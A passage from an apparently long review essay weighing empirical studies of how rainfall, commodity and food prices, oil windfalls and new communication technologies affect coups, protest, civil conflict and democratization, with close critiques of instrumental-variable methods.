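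Without the instrument, Miguel and colleagues found no clear link between growth and conflict. They suspect that large errors in African income figures hid a real effect. But random errors should only shrink an estimate toward zero, and some of the ordinary estimates fell slightly on the wrong side of it. They admit that this casts some doubt on their explanation.

Slumps had about the same effect in richer and more democratic African countries as in the others. Andersen and Krishnarajan, by contrast, found that slumps endangered democracies with poor bureaucracies much more than those with good ones. The African result is a weak test of whether institutions help, because most of the countries were poor and undemocratic.

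### Low rain or falling rain

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to measuring rain by its change from the year before. Rain tends to return to normal after an unusual year. If a country gets 125 units of rain in a very wet year and its normal 100 the next, the change counts as a fall of 20%, although farmers had an ordinary season. A link between falling rain and conflict could therefore mean either that conflict follows dry years or that it follows wet years after a delay.

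To tell these apart, Ciccone related conflict to the amount of rain in each year. Miguel and Satyanath (2011) did the same in their reply, *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*. The table shows by how many percentage points 10% more rain changed the chance of conflict in the data up to 1999.

| | Rain in the same year | Rain one year earlier | Rain two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
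| Outbreak of conflict (Ciccone) | −0.7 | −0.2 | +1.5 |
| Any conflict, new or continuing (Miguel and Satyanath) | −0.7 | −1.1 | +1.0 |

If dry years caused conflict, the numbers in the first two columns should be clearly negative. Only the +1.5 is clearly different from zero, and it would mean that conflict tended to break out two years after a wet year, which no theory had predicted.

Miguel and Satyanath note that the last two numbers in their row nearly cancel out, as expected if people respond to the change in rain between those years. They cite evidence that people react strongly to losing what they are used to, an idea close to Davies's J-curve. When they repeated the calculation with amounts of rain instead of changes, a five-point fall in growth raised the chance of conflict by about 9.5 points, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

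With data up to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rain and conflict. Miguel and Satyanath replied that rain had stopped predicting African growth after 1999, perhaps because other industries had expanded, so data from later years cannot be used to test whether growth affects conflict. Both claims could be true. Miguel and Satyanath also warned that revisions to the conflict and rainfall data had changed some results for the same years. The original finding is therefore suggestive, but too fragile to support a precise estimate.

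### Drought, democracy and coups

Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used rainfall to study regime change in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. When rainfall was 10% lower, income per head was about 0.8% lower that year, and the chance that an autocracy would become a democracy rose by about 1.25 percentage points the year after, compared with an average chance of 3.6%. Twice as many transitions to democracy followed very dry years as very wet ones. For example, Madagascar moved to free elections after a severe drought in 1990, and a drought preceded Mali's elections of 1992.

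Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts this pattern, because people have less to lose by revolting during a temporary slump. If the effect works through farm incomes, it should be weaker where farming is a smaller part of the economy. In those countries, 10% less rain raised the chance of democratization by about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points in the more agricultural ones. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

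In *Extreme Weather Events and the Support for Democracy*, Cerkez (2025) found that droughts reduced support for democracy among people exposed to autocratic rule. This decline may have coincided with fewer people joining demonstrations. If so, popular pressure for democracy may not explain why transitions follow droughts.

Brückner and Ciccone found no clear effect of rainfall on coups in democracies, but they had only 255 country-years of democracy to study. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 10% less rain runs from about 2 percentage points less coup risk to 2 points more. Because 10% less rain lowers income by only 0.8%, these results can't rule out that a 5% fall in income raises coup risk by as much as 14 points.

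Kim (2016), in *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups*, did find an effect on coup attempts. He used rain and temperature to isolate short-lived shocks to growth, and repeated the analysis with four sources of income data. When weather lowered growth by 6 to 8 percentage points, the chance of a coup attempt rose by 9 to 11 points, according to Kim's summary of the results. Without using weather as an instrument, the estimated increase for the same fall in growth was only 0.08 to 0.6 points. Changes in growth caused by oil prices, which tend to last, had little effect, as the coup arithmetic predicts for a lasting loss of income.

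### Whether so large a gap is credible

Kim's estimate is at least 15 times as large with the instrument as without it. He suggests that the estimate without it is too small because the income data are bad and because it mixes short shocks with lasting ones. Both explanations are reasonable, but they probably account for only part of the gap.

The correlations between Kim's four measures of growth ranged from 0.49 to 0.78. If their errors were random and unrelated, the ordinary estimate would be between about half and three quarters of the true effect. If short shocks also made up only half of the variation in growth, and lasting ones had no effect, the estimate would be halved further. Together, these problems could make a true effect of 2.4 points look like 0.6. An effect of 9 points would look that small only if the data were far worse than the correlations suggest, which is possible because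 the four sources draw on many of the same national statistics and may share their errors.

Reverse causation probably doesn't explain the gap either, because investors who leave when they expect a coup would make the ordinary estimate too large, not too small.

Kim's effect size is also extrapolated from much smaller shocks. Brückner and Ciccone's estimate implies that rainfall would have to drop by more than half to reduce income by 6 to 8%. If the effect were linear, a rise in growth of the same size would reduce the chance of a coup attempt by 9 to 11 percentage points. In most countries the chance is too low to fall that far, since Powell and Thyne's records imply an average of only about five attempts per 100 country-years. Kim's results are better evidence that short slumps encourage coup attempts than of the size of the effect.

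### What else rain affects

All these estimates assume that weather affects politics only through income, which is known as the exclusion restriction. Small violations can cause large errors, because the method divides rain's effect on politics by its small effect on growth. Suppose that 20% less rain slows growth by one percentage point and also raises the chance of a coup by one point through another channel, such as higher food prices in the capital. The method would attribute that increase in risk to slower growth, so a seven-point fall in growth would appear to raise the risk by seven points even if growth had no effect on coups.

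Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, used drought as an instrument for urban protest instead of growth in 39 African countries from 1990 to 2007. She estimated that a drought raised the chance of a coup attempt by about 5.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it, because it led to longer protests. This effect is a specific reason for concern about using drought as an instrument for growth.

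Kim also thinks that part of the effect comes through protests, which is consistent with his method if lost income causes the protests. But if drought causes protests by raising food prices in cities, his estimate overstates the effect of growth. Conversely, a drought that leaves a government unable to pay its soldiers could cause a coup without any protests, and Gerling's estimate would still include that coup in the effect of protest.

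Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, shows how common this problem is. Researchers have used weather as an instrument for many different variables. Each study assumes that weather affects its chosen variable, which gives other researchers a reason to doubt that weather affects their outcome in only one way. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. A potential violation matters in a given study only if the variable also influences that study's outcome, but Mellon calculates that many are large enough to overturn published results.

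Weather may also affect unrest in ways other than through income. Heat may make people more aggressive, drought can drive young men from villages into cities, where they can organize more easily, and rain makes it harder to gather a large crowd. Floods can also stop an army from reaching rebels, although Miguel and colleagues found no effect of rain on the extent of usable roads. A World Bank blog post calls this test suggestive but not definitive, because heavy rain in Zambia can cut off whole districts for months.

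A more direct test comes from India, where rain predicts riots about as well in districts downstream of dams as in other districts, even though the dams make incomes there much less sensitive to rain. This suggests that rain can affect unrest without changing incomes.

Neighboring countries tend to have droughts at the same time and may share political trends, so a drought across the Sahel, for example, provides less evidence than the number of countries it hits would suggest. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) simulated data in which rain had no effect on the outcome and found that standard tests could still show an effect in up to 99% of cases.

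### Export prices

World commodity prices offer another natural experiment, since most countries are too small to affect the price of what they export. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, found that changes in export prices had no effect on the outbreak of conflict, even when the changes were large and the countries were at high risk. Rising prices were weakly associated with shorter and less deadly wars. In a working paper, Bazzi and Blattman (2011) had also found little evidence that prices affected coups. They suspected that errors and journals' preference for striking results had distorted earlier research on political instability.

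The lack of an effect on coups does not necessarily conflict with Kim's result, because commodity price changes tend to last. But the way researchers measure export prices can also hide an effect. They usually combine the prices into an index that gives more weight to a country's larger exports. Suppose a country earns equal amounts from coffee and cotton, whose prices stand at 200 and 100. If unrest in the coffee region reduces coffee's share of exports to 20%, an index that updates its weights will fall by about 19% even though neither price has changed. The index then partly measures the effects of unrest instead of its causes.

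Bazzi and Blattman weighted commodity prices by exports from two to four years earlier, so the weights changed over time. In *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, Ciccone (2025) reanalyzed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 using fixed weights. With this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%. With changing weights, the effect was less than half as large and could have been due to chance.

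Ciccone's support for a link between farm income and war is notable because he had been a leading critic of the rainfall evidence. He did not reexamine Bazzi and Blattman's results on coups, which the same problem with the weights could have affected.

### Food prices

Higher farm prices may discourage war by making farming pay better than fighting, but they also make food more expensive for people who have to buy it. Those people often live in cities, close to the government. The same price rise could therefore reduce rebellion in the countryside and increase protest in the capital.

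*Food Prices and Political Instability* (Arezki and Brückner, 2011) covers more than 120 countries from 1970 to 2007. In low-income countries, higher world food prices led to more riots, demonstrations and civil conflict, and made institutions less democratic. The paper found no clear effects in high-income countries, where people spend a smaller share of their income on food. Brückner also found that African countries became more democratic after poor rains. That is hard to reconcile with the result for democracy here, because poor rains also tend to make food scarce.

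Bellemare (2015), in *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, used monthly worldwide data from 1990 to 2011. Because unrest can also raise food prices, he used natural disasters as an instrument for prices. He found that higher prices increased unrest but more volatile prices did not. O'Trakoun (2015), in *Food Price Uncertainty and Political Conflict*, disagrees, at least in theory, presenting a model in which uncertainty about commodity export prices can itself cause civil conflict.

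Natural disasters may violate the exclusion restriction too, because people may protest a government's response to an earthquake or flood even if food prices don't change. Bellemare also measures food-related unrest of any kind, and most riots do not bring down a government.

### Bread and the Arab uprisings

Many people have blamed food prices for the Arab uprisings of 2010–2011. Russia banned wheat exports in August 2010 after a severe drought, and the world price of wheat roughly doubled between June 2010 and February 2011. Marco Lagi and two colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute argued that unrest becomes likely once the United Nations' food price index passes about 210, as it did in 2008 and again around the start of 2011. They had warned the US government of this danger four days before Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire on December 17,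 2010, which set off the protests.

That warning counts in their favor, but they based the threshold on only two price peaks. The index then stayed near or above 210 for most of the next three years, yet rulers did not fall on the same scale again.

The price of bread is an unlikely cause of the Arab Spring, because the governments of Tunisia and Egypt controlled it. Egypt's subsidized loaf had cost five piastres, less than one US cent, since 1989. Other food was becoming more expensive, especially in Egypt, and protesters in Cairo chanted for "bread, freedom and social justice". But in Tunisia, where the uprisings began, overall consumer prices rose by only about 4% in 2010.

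World prices also cannot explain why some rulers fell and others did not. Most Arab countries import much of their grain, so the wheat shock hit nearly all of them. Algeria had riots over sugar and cooking oil prices in January 2011, but the government cut taxes on both, and President Abdelaziz Bouteflika stayed in power until 2019. Bahrain had a mass uprising although it was a rich country. During the 2008 price spike, Haiti's senators dismissed the prime minister after food riots, but Ben Ali and Mubarak stayed in office.

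Food prices probably added to the anger in 2011, while the success of the protests in Tunisia encouraged people elsewhere. Earlier riots in Egypt and Tunisia were much more clearly connected to food prices. Sadat cut Egypt's food subsidies in January 1977, and Bourguiba's government more than doubled the price of bread in Tunisia around the end of 1983. Riots broke out almost at once each time, and both presidents restored the old prices and stayed in office for years. On January 13, 2011, Ben Ali also promised cheaper bread, milk and sugar, but the protests continued and he fled Tunisia the next day.

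## Oil and other resource windfalls

In February and March 2011, soon after Mubarak fell, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on wages, housing and benefits. Saudi Arabia had only small protests, and Abdullah ruled until he died in 2015. Muammar Qaddafi also had plenty of oil money, but Libyan rebels with NATO air support overthrew him later in 2011.

A government can collect oil income without taxing its citizens, and might one day do the same with income from AI. People who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in government. The government can also use the money to reward the supporters it depends on. In Ecuador in 1989, 14.5% of oil revenue went directly to the military (cited in Andersen and Aslaksen, 2013, *Oil and Political Survival*). Governments can also borrow against oil still in the ground. In the late 1990s Angola's government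 borrowed against future production, bought weapons and destroyed the UNITA rebels as a conventional army.

But oil also makes power more valuable to rivals, including officers in the ruler's own army.

Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, model how much a ruler will spend on staying in power. Suppose a challenger has a 50% chance of ousting a ruler who spends nothing on bribes or police, and each billion dollars spent on them halves that chance. The first billion cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, the second by 12.5 and the third by about 6. If holding office is worth $2 billion to the ruler, the first cut in risk is worth only $500 million, less than it costs, so the ruler spends nothing and lets the challenger compete fairly. If future oil income makes office worth $5 billion, spending $1 billion is worthwhile. The ruler would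 spend $2 billion if office were worth $10 billion, and $3 billion if it were worth $20 billion.

In Caselli and Tesei's model, a small windfall changes nothing in a democracy, makes a mild autocracy noticeably harsher, and has little effect on an autocracy that is already very harsh. The model also implies that countries with a lot of oil should be autocracies, but Norway is a democracy. Caselli and Tesei suggest that oil-rich democracies may have citizens who are quicker to punish abuses of power, or leaders who gain less from holding office.

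### How long oil-rich rulers last

Most studies find that oil helps autocratic governments survive. In *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World, 1960–1999*, Benjamin Smith (2004) compared 107 developing countries and found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars. Differences in repression did not explain the result.

Andersen and Aslaksen followed more than 600 governments in up to 152 countries from 1975 to 2006. When oil's share of the economy was one standard deviation higher, a government could expect about ten more months in power. This effect came entirely from nondemocracies. Minerals and diamonds that people can dig up with simple tools were associated with shorter stays in office, perhaps because opponents can also use them to raise money.

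These results provide little evidence about coups inside a ruling party, because Andersen and Aslaksen measured how long the leader's party stayed in power, if the leader had one. When General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew Alfredo Stroessner in Paraguay in 1989, they recorded no change, because both men belonged to the Colorado Party. Cuaresma, Oberhofer and Raschky (2011) instead measured individual dictators' time in office and, according to Andersen and Aslaksen, also found that dictators with more oil lasted significantly longer.

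Rulers may pump more oil when they feel threatened, so current production is partly a result of politics. Andersen and Aslaksen got similar results with proven reserves, which are harder to change quickly. Brausmann and Grieg (2023) used giant oil and gas discoveries, whose timing depends partly on luck, and found that a discovery lowered an autocrat's hazard of losing power by 30–50%. For a ruler with a steady 10% chance of falling each year, this would lengthen the expected time left in office from 10 years to 14–20 years.

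*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2013) covers 114 countries from 1947 to 2007, with about 100 cases of one autocracy replacing another and about 90 transitions to democracy. When a country's oil income per head was roughly three times its own average, the odds that a rival group would set up a new autocracy were about a third lower (95% range 8% to 50%). The paper found no such effect on democratization. Oil income also went with higher military spending, which may have helped deter coups.

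The contrast between the two outcomes is uncertain because the range for democratization runs from 37% lower odds to 46% higher. Oil could therefore reduce the chance of democratization by as much as it reduces the chance of a new autocracy. Oil-rich autocracies democratized less often than oil-poor ones, but the two groups may differ in many other ways.

### Windfalls and the character of the regime

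To test their model, Caselli and Tesei identified the main export commodity of each of 131 countries and tracked its world price from 1962 to 2009. They measured political change with the Polity score, which runs from −10 for extreme autocracy to +10 for full democracy. Price rises had no clear effect on democracies. They made autocracies more autocratic, especially mild ones, though the average effect across all autocracies fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between mild and harsh autocracies was clearer.

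Caselli and Tesei calculate that a 10% price increase eventually lowers a mild autocracy's score of −2 by 1.65 points and a harsher autocracy's score of −6 by 0.8 points. These long-run figures seem to apply only if the price keeps rising by 10% every year. Their coefficients imply that a single 10% rise would lower the milder autocracy's score by only about 0.1 points.

Kazakhstan is one example. The price of oil doubled over three years, and in 2002 President Nursultan Nazarbayev introduced strict rules for registering political parties. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 within a year, and the country's score fell from −4 to −6.

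A harsher regime does not always last longer. In El Salvador, coffee prices rose by an average of 41% a year in the three years before General Carlos Humberto Romero won the February 1977 election by fraud. Troops attacked protesters, a new law removed most limits on violence against civilians, and the country's score fell from −1 to −6. Romero's officers overthrew him in October 1979.

### Whether there is a resource curse at all

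Oil-rich countries might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, so Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back as far as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that only eight became less democratic as their resource income grew. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harmful effect of oil on democracy in a statistical model covering 163 countries.

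In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the study of the 53 countries had no control group. If an oil producer's democracy score rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 20 to 50, oil may have held the producer back by 20 points even though it became more democratic. After the mid-1970s, countries with oil became more democratic on average, but countries without it did so faster.

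This objection does not apply to the model of 163 countries, which took worldwide trends into account. Andersen and Ross argued that most of that model's long record was uninformative. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per head (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Host governments then took over the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new terms. By one estimate, this raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

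Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil in the 163-country model change around 1980 and found that oil made countries less democratic in the later period.

The estimated effect of oil income on democracy depends heavily on which year Andersen and Ross choose for the break. With a break in 1980, about $2,600 more oil income per head lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the same increase lowered the score by 4.7 points. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in scores among oil producers after 1984.

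The date also coincides with other changes. Many of the countries that became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s were in Latin America and Eastern Europe, where foreign support for dictators was declining as the Cold War ended. Many oil-rich autocracies were in the Middle East, where Western governments kept supporting friendly monarchs. Comparing each country with itself does not remove influences that change over time. But the Middle East does not explain the whole pattern, since Wright and colleagues found a similar gap between oil-rich and oil-poor autocracies elsewhere.

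If nationalization made oil politically important, oil should also have protected autocrats from rivals better after 1980 than before. Wright and colleagues' estimates of this protection are higher after 1980, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Smith later criticized the kind of result he had published in 2004. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Smith and Waldner (2021) argue that oil can affect which countries exist. Without oil and the foreign protection it attracted, small Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar might have become provinces of larger neighbors and never appeared in the data as long-lived autocracies. When they corrected for this, the link between oil and the survival of autocracies disappeared. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, they suggest that a curse may exist only in certain periods or places, and note that oil revenue arguably paid for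 decades of democracy in Venezuela.

The survivorship problem is most serious for comparisons between countries. It is less serious for Caselli and Tesei, who studied how existing countries responded to changing prices, and for Wright and colleagues' finding about rival autocrats, which came from changes within countries. The evidence that oil money helps existing autocrats tighten their control and fend off rivals is therefore stronger than the evidence that oil prevents democracy.

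### Oil on land and at sea

Rebels can steal oil from a pipeline or seize a well on land, but they can rarely reach a platform at sea. Andersen, Nordvik and Tesei (2022), in *Oil Price Shocks and Conflict Escalation*, used this difference to study civil conflict in 132 countries from 1962 to 2009. They estimate that a large rise in the oil price (one standard deviation) increases the yearly chance that conflict breaks out or gets worse by 3 percentage points in Iraq, where the oil is on land, or about 28% above the usual risk. In Azerbaijan, where most oil is offshore, the same rise lowers the chance by 1.6 points, or 39%. The effect changes from lowering the risk to raising it when more than about 38% of a country's oil comes from land.

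In countries with mostly onshore oil, rebel groups also became more numerous and stronger relative to the government when oil prices rose. In Indonesia, the Free Aceh Movement, which wanted a larger share of oil income for local people, launched an offensive in 1976 and grew over the next three years as prices rose. The government defeated it around 1980, as prices began to fall.

Nordvik (2019) found the same contrast for coups. Higher oil prices made coups more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in those with mostly offshore oil. Theft by rebels cannot fully explain this, because coups come from inside the state. Nordvik suggests that governments build up their armies to guard onshore oil fields, and that a larger army is better able to seize power.

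This could help explain why Kim found that growth driven by oil prices had little effect on coup attempts. If such growth raises the risk in some oil producers and lowers it in others, the average effect can be close to zero.

### Economic crises and falling oil income

Resource income may be most useful to a ruler when the rest of the economy is in trouble. Krishnarajan tested this with data on autocracies since 1875 and found that economic crises put autocrats at less risk of irregular removal if they had resource income. Krishnarajan argues that resources help by bringing in a constant income, paying for repression and making it easier to borrow abroad. Omar Bongo of Gabon, an oil producer, stayed in power through a recession from 1977 to 1988 and ruled until he died in 2009. But Hastings Banda survived two recessions in Malawi in the 1980s without oil, so Bongo's survival alone doesn't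 show that oil kept him in power.

Resource income is steady only if prices hold up. When a crisis starts with a drought or a run on local banks, oil exports still bring in foreign currency. But a world slump can reduce oil income along with other revenue, and lenders may then refuse to lend against future production.

Many oil producers save part of their income in good years. If a government needs $100 billion a year and its income falls to $60 billion, savings of $120 billion will cover the gap for three years. After that it has to borrow, raise taxes or cut spending. Cuts can be harder if the government hired more people during the boom. In Trinidad and Tobago, the government employed half of all formal workers during the country's boom. Governments in Ecuador repeatedly tried to cut spending but gave way under public pressure.

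Englund, Vincent and Kopchick (2023), in *The Effect of Crude Oil Price Changes on Civil Conflict Intensity*, argue that low oil prices can also make fighting worse, because a state that relies on oil sales then struggles to pay for its army. This is the reverse of what happened in Aceh. But low prices can also weaken rebels who live off stolen oil, so the result probably depends on which side needs the oil more.

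Falling prices do not seem to bring down regimes quickly. Smith found that neither booms nor busts significantly affected how long regimes lasted in the countries most dependent on exports, although protests were more common during the bust. Savings and loans could explain some of this delay. Andersen and Ross found that the effect of oil income on democracy was almost five times as large over five years as over one.

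In Zambia, President Kenneth Kaunda banned rival parties in 1972 to secure his power and his control of copper income. Copper prices slumped in 1975, but Kaunda stayed in office until he lost an election in 1991. The price of oil fell by about half in 1986, and riots followed in Algeria in October 1988. The government legalized opposition parties, but in January 1992 the army forced out President Chadli Bendjedid and canceled an election that Islamists were winning. Venezuela's economy collapsed after the oil price fell in 2014, yet neither the army nor mass protests removed President Nicolás Maduro, who held power until American forces seized him in January 2026.

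## New communication technologies and protest

In Kuran's account of revolt, people who dislike their government stay home because they can't tell how many others would join them. A new way to communicate can change that even if nobody gets poorer. It can also help the government persuade people or watch them.

Economists usually study how new communication technologies affect protest with rollout studies, which compare places that got a technology earlier with places that got it later. Suppose protests rise from 10 to 16 a year in a region that gains a phone signal, and from 8 to 11 in a region that doesn't have one yet. Protests in the first region would probably have risen by about 3 without the signal, so researchers attribute only the other 3 to the phones.

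This comparison fails if the places that got the technology first were already changing in other ways. Phone companies, for example, build first in large cities, where they expect the most customers and where crowds also gather. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, such as hills that block a radio signal or lightning that damages phone equipment.

### Printing and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by about 1450, and Martin Luther began his challenge to the Catholic Church in 1517. Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600.

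Some cities might have had both a press and many Protestants because their people were rich and literate, so Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press. Printers spread outward from Mainz, and nearby cities tended to get a press sooner. But Mainz is in Germany, where the Reformation began and where many princes and city councils were strong enough to defy the emperor. Distance from Mainz could partly measure distance from those conditions, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

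A city could also change its religion without changing its government. Gustav Vasa of Sweden broke with Rome, took over church property and ruled until he died in 1560.

### Radio in Germany before and after 1933

In the last years of the Weimar Republic, political news on German radio favored the government. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used differences in radio reception across the country to show that broadcasts reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis took control of broadcasting in 1933 and erased this effect within a month.

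Radio was not powerful enough to stop the Nazis, whose share of the national vote rose from 18% in September 1930 to 37% in July 1932. Hitler was already chancellor when his party took over the stations, so radio did not bring him to power either.

Radio helped Hitler consolidate his rule. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts brought in new party members and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best in places with a long history of anti-Semitism and backfired where anti-Semitism had historically been low.

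### Mobile phones in Africa

In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) compared small areas across all of Africa between 1998 and 2012. Second-generation (2G) mobile networks, which carried calls and texts but very little internet, were spreading quickly in those years, often to places that had never had landlines. Lightning damages the equipment, so areas with frequent storms got coverage more slowly, and Manacorda and Tesei used this as their instrument.

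The researchers found that phones increased protest only during economic downturns. *Liberation Technology*, their summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, reports that when national growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person increased by 8% to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on which record of protests they used.

Phones therefore amplified the effect of economic downturns on protest. A fall in growth that raised protests by 10% in an area without phones would raise them by roughly 18% to 33% in an area with full coverage. In a downturn people have less to lose by protesting, and phones help them learn how bad things are and find out who else is going. Survey data suggested that information and coordination each accounted for about half of the effect. The effect was especially strong in cities, in undemocratic countries, in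 areas with a history of conflict and where the state controlled the traditional media.

If this is right, the same recession could produce more unrest today than in 1980, and older evidence on recessions may understate the current risk. A study that averaged good and bad economic years could wrongly conclude that phones have little effect on protest.

Two objections to the result are not very convincing. The first is that the protest counts come from news reports, and phones make it easier for journalists to hear about protests. But better reporting should raise the count in good years too, and surveys that asked people whether they had protested gave similar results. The second is that storms bring rain, which could affect protest through harvests. If so, lightning should have predicted protests before phones arrived, but it did not. That test cannot rule out an effect from other electronic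 equipment that arrived at the same time as phones.

Manacorda and Tesei studied protests, not coups. Gerling found that longer protests raise the risk of a coup, which suggests that phones could make coups more likely in a downturn. But this inference combines two separate studies, and nobody has shown the link directly.

### Social media in Russia

Pavel Durov launched VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook, in 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. His fellow students were the first to join, followed by their friends and relatives in their home cities. Five years later, VK was more popular in cities that had sent many students to the university in Durov's time. The number of students a city had sent a few years earlier or later was not linked to VK's popularity there.

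Protests over a fraudulent parliamentary election broke out across Russia in December 2011. In *Social Media and Protest Participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied how use of the social network VK affected these protests in 625 cities. As an instrument for VK use, they used the home cities of people who had studied with its founder, Pavel Durov. They found that 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%.

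These figures depended on wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which Enikolopov and colleagues corrected in an *Online Corrigendum* (2023). The errors had affected the cities' distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which the model controls for. With the correct distances, the instrument's F-statistic fell from 11 to 0.7, far too low to be useful. They argue that this is a technical problem, because the two corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated. When they used driving distances instead, the F-statistic rose to 14, and the estimates were 4.3 percentage points and 18%.

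Several other corrections gave similar results, but the evidence is weaker than it looked in 2020. With the original method and the right coordinates, the number of students still predicted protests but no longer clearly predicted VK use, so something other than VK might connect student numbers to protests. The corrected estimate has a 95% range of about 1.6 to 11.6 points. Without the instrument, the estimate is only about 0.5 points, and the gap between the two estimates is almost as suspicious as the one in Kim's study of coups.

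Enikolopov and colleagues conclude that VK mainly made protests easier to organize. It does not seem to have turned people against the government. Cities with more users gave more votes to the government's side in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and a few weeks before the protests, people there were less likely to say they might join one. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where organizing is harder. Protests were smaller where users were split between VK and Facebook, even though people discussed the fraud on both. VK also had no effect until it had enough users in a city, much as Kuran's model would suggest. The protests did not bring down the government, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election in March 2012.

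In *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), Leopoldo Fergusson and Carlos Molina found a similar effect worldwide. When Facebook became available in a new language, protests increased in countries where people spoke it. The effect was stronger where governments were either very accountable or hardly accountable at all.

### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) networks let people browse the web and share videos on their phones. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) combined maps of 3G coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Over that decade, 39% of the population in a typical region gained access, which reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. The effect on approval was about as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment,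 according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021).

Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell further where the government controlled the traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G raised approval of the government. Actual corruption scandals also changed opinions more in regions with 3G. These findings suggest that the internet damaged governments partly because people learned the truth about them online, although Guriev and colleagues had no data to test the role of false stories.

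Older 2G phones did not reduce approval of the government, and may have been associated with slightly higher approval. This does not contradict the African study, because a small minority can organize a protest while most people's opinions stay the same.

Guriev and colleagues also examined 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies. A decade of 3G expansion reduced the governing party's share of the vote by 4.7 percentage points. It increased the vote for right-wing populists by 4.6 points and for left-wing populists by 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. When populists were in government, 3G expansion reduced their vote too. In later work, Manacorda, Guido Tabellini and Tesei found that mobile internet increased support for extreme right-wing parties in Europe.

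### Propaganda, shutdowns and surveillance

The Russian government did not expect the protests of 2011 and had no time to prepare. In *Social media and protest participation* (2023), Enikolopov and colleagues warn that governments expecting protests may censor plans for them or manipulate what people see online. In 2014 Durov said that Russia's security service had demanded personal data on people who used VK to organize protests in Ukraine. He left the company and the country that year.

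In *The internet and political protest in autocracies* (2019), Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød used internet traffic to measure internet use in cities across more than 60 autocracies. They found that cities with more internet use had fewer protests. But the University of Konstanz's *Dictators' love-hate relationship with digital communication technology* explains that digital tools helped protests that had already formed. This fits the evidence from Africa and Russia, where phones and social media mattered after a recession or a stolen election had given people a reason to protest.

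Kris Ruijgrok found the opposite for the total number of protests. Across more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013, greater internet use was associated with more protests under authoritarian rule. The findings may differ partly because governments help decide who gets the internet. In *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, Rød and Weidmann found that autocracies that tried to prevent independent public debate were more likely to introduce the internet. If those governments were also better at preventing protest, the internet would look more useful to autocrats than it is.

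A government can also block communication, but this is risky. Egypt cut off nearly all internet and mobile phone service on January 28, 2011, and Mubarak fell two weeks later. Iran shut down most of its internet for about a week in November 2019 while security forces killed hundreds of protesters, and its government survived. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested in the streets, police shot some of them dead, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned within a week of the ban. Governments often take such steps when they are already in trouble, so simply comparing countries that did and didn't take them would not show whether these measures work.

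Surveillance lets a government identify protesters without disconnecting everyone else. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China by comparing 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After local unrest, the authorities bought more facial recognition technology, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The sales also helped Chinese companies develop better AI.

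After a protest, officials may also hire more police, arrest the organizers or settle the complaint, so the effect of the cameras is hard to separate from the effects of these other responses. The list of unrest comes from news reports, so better censorship could look like fewer protests.

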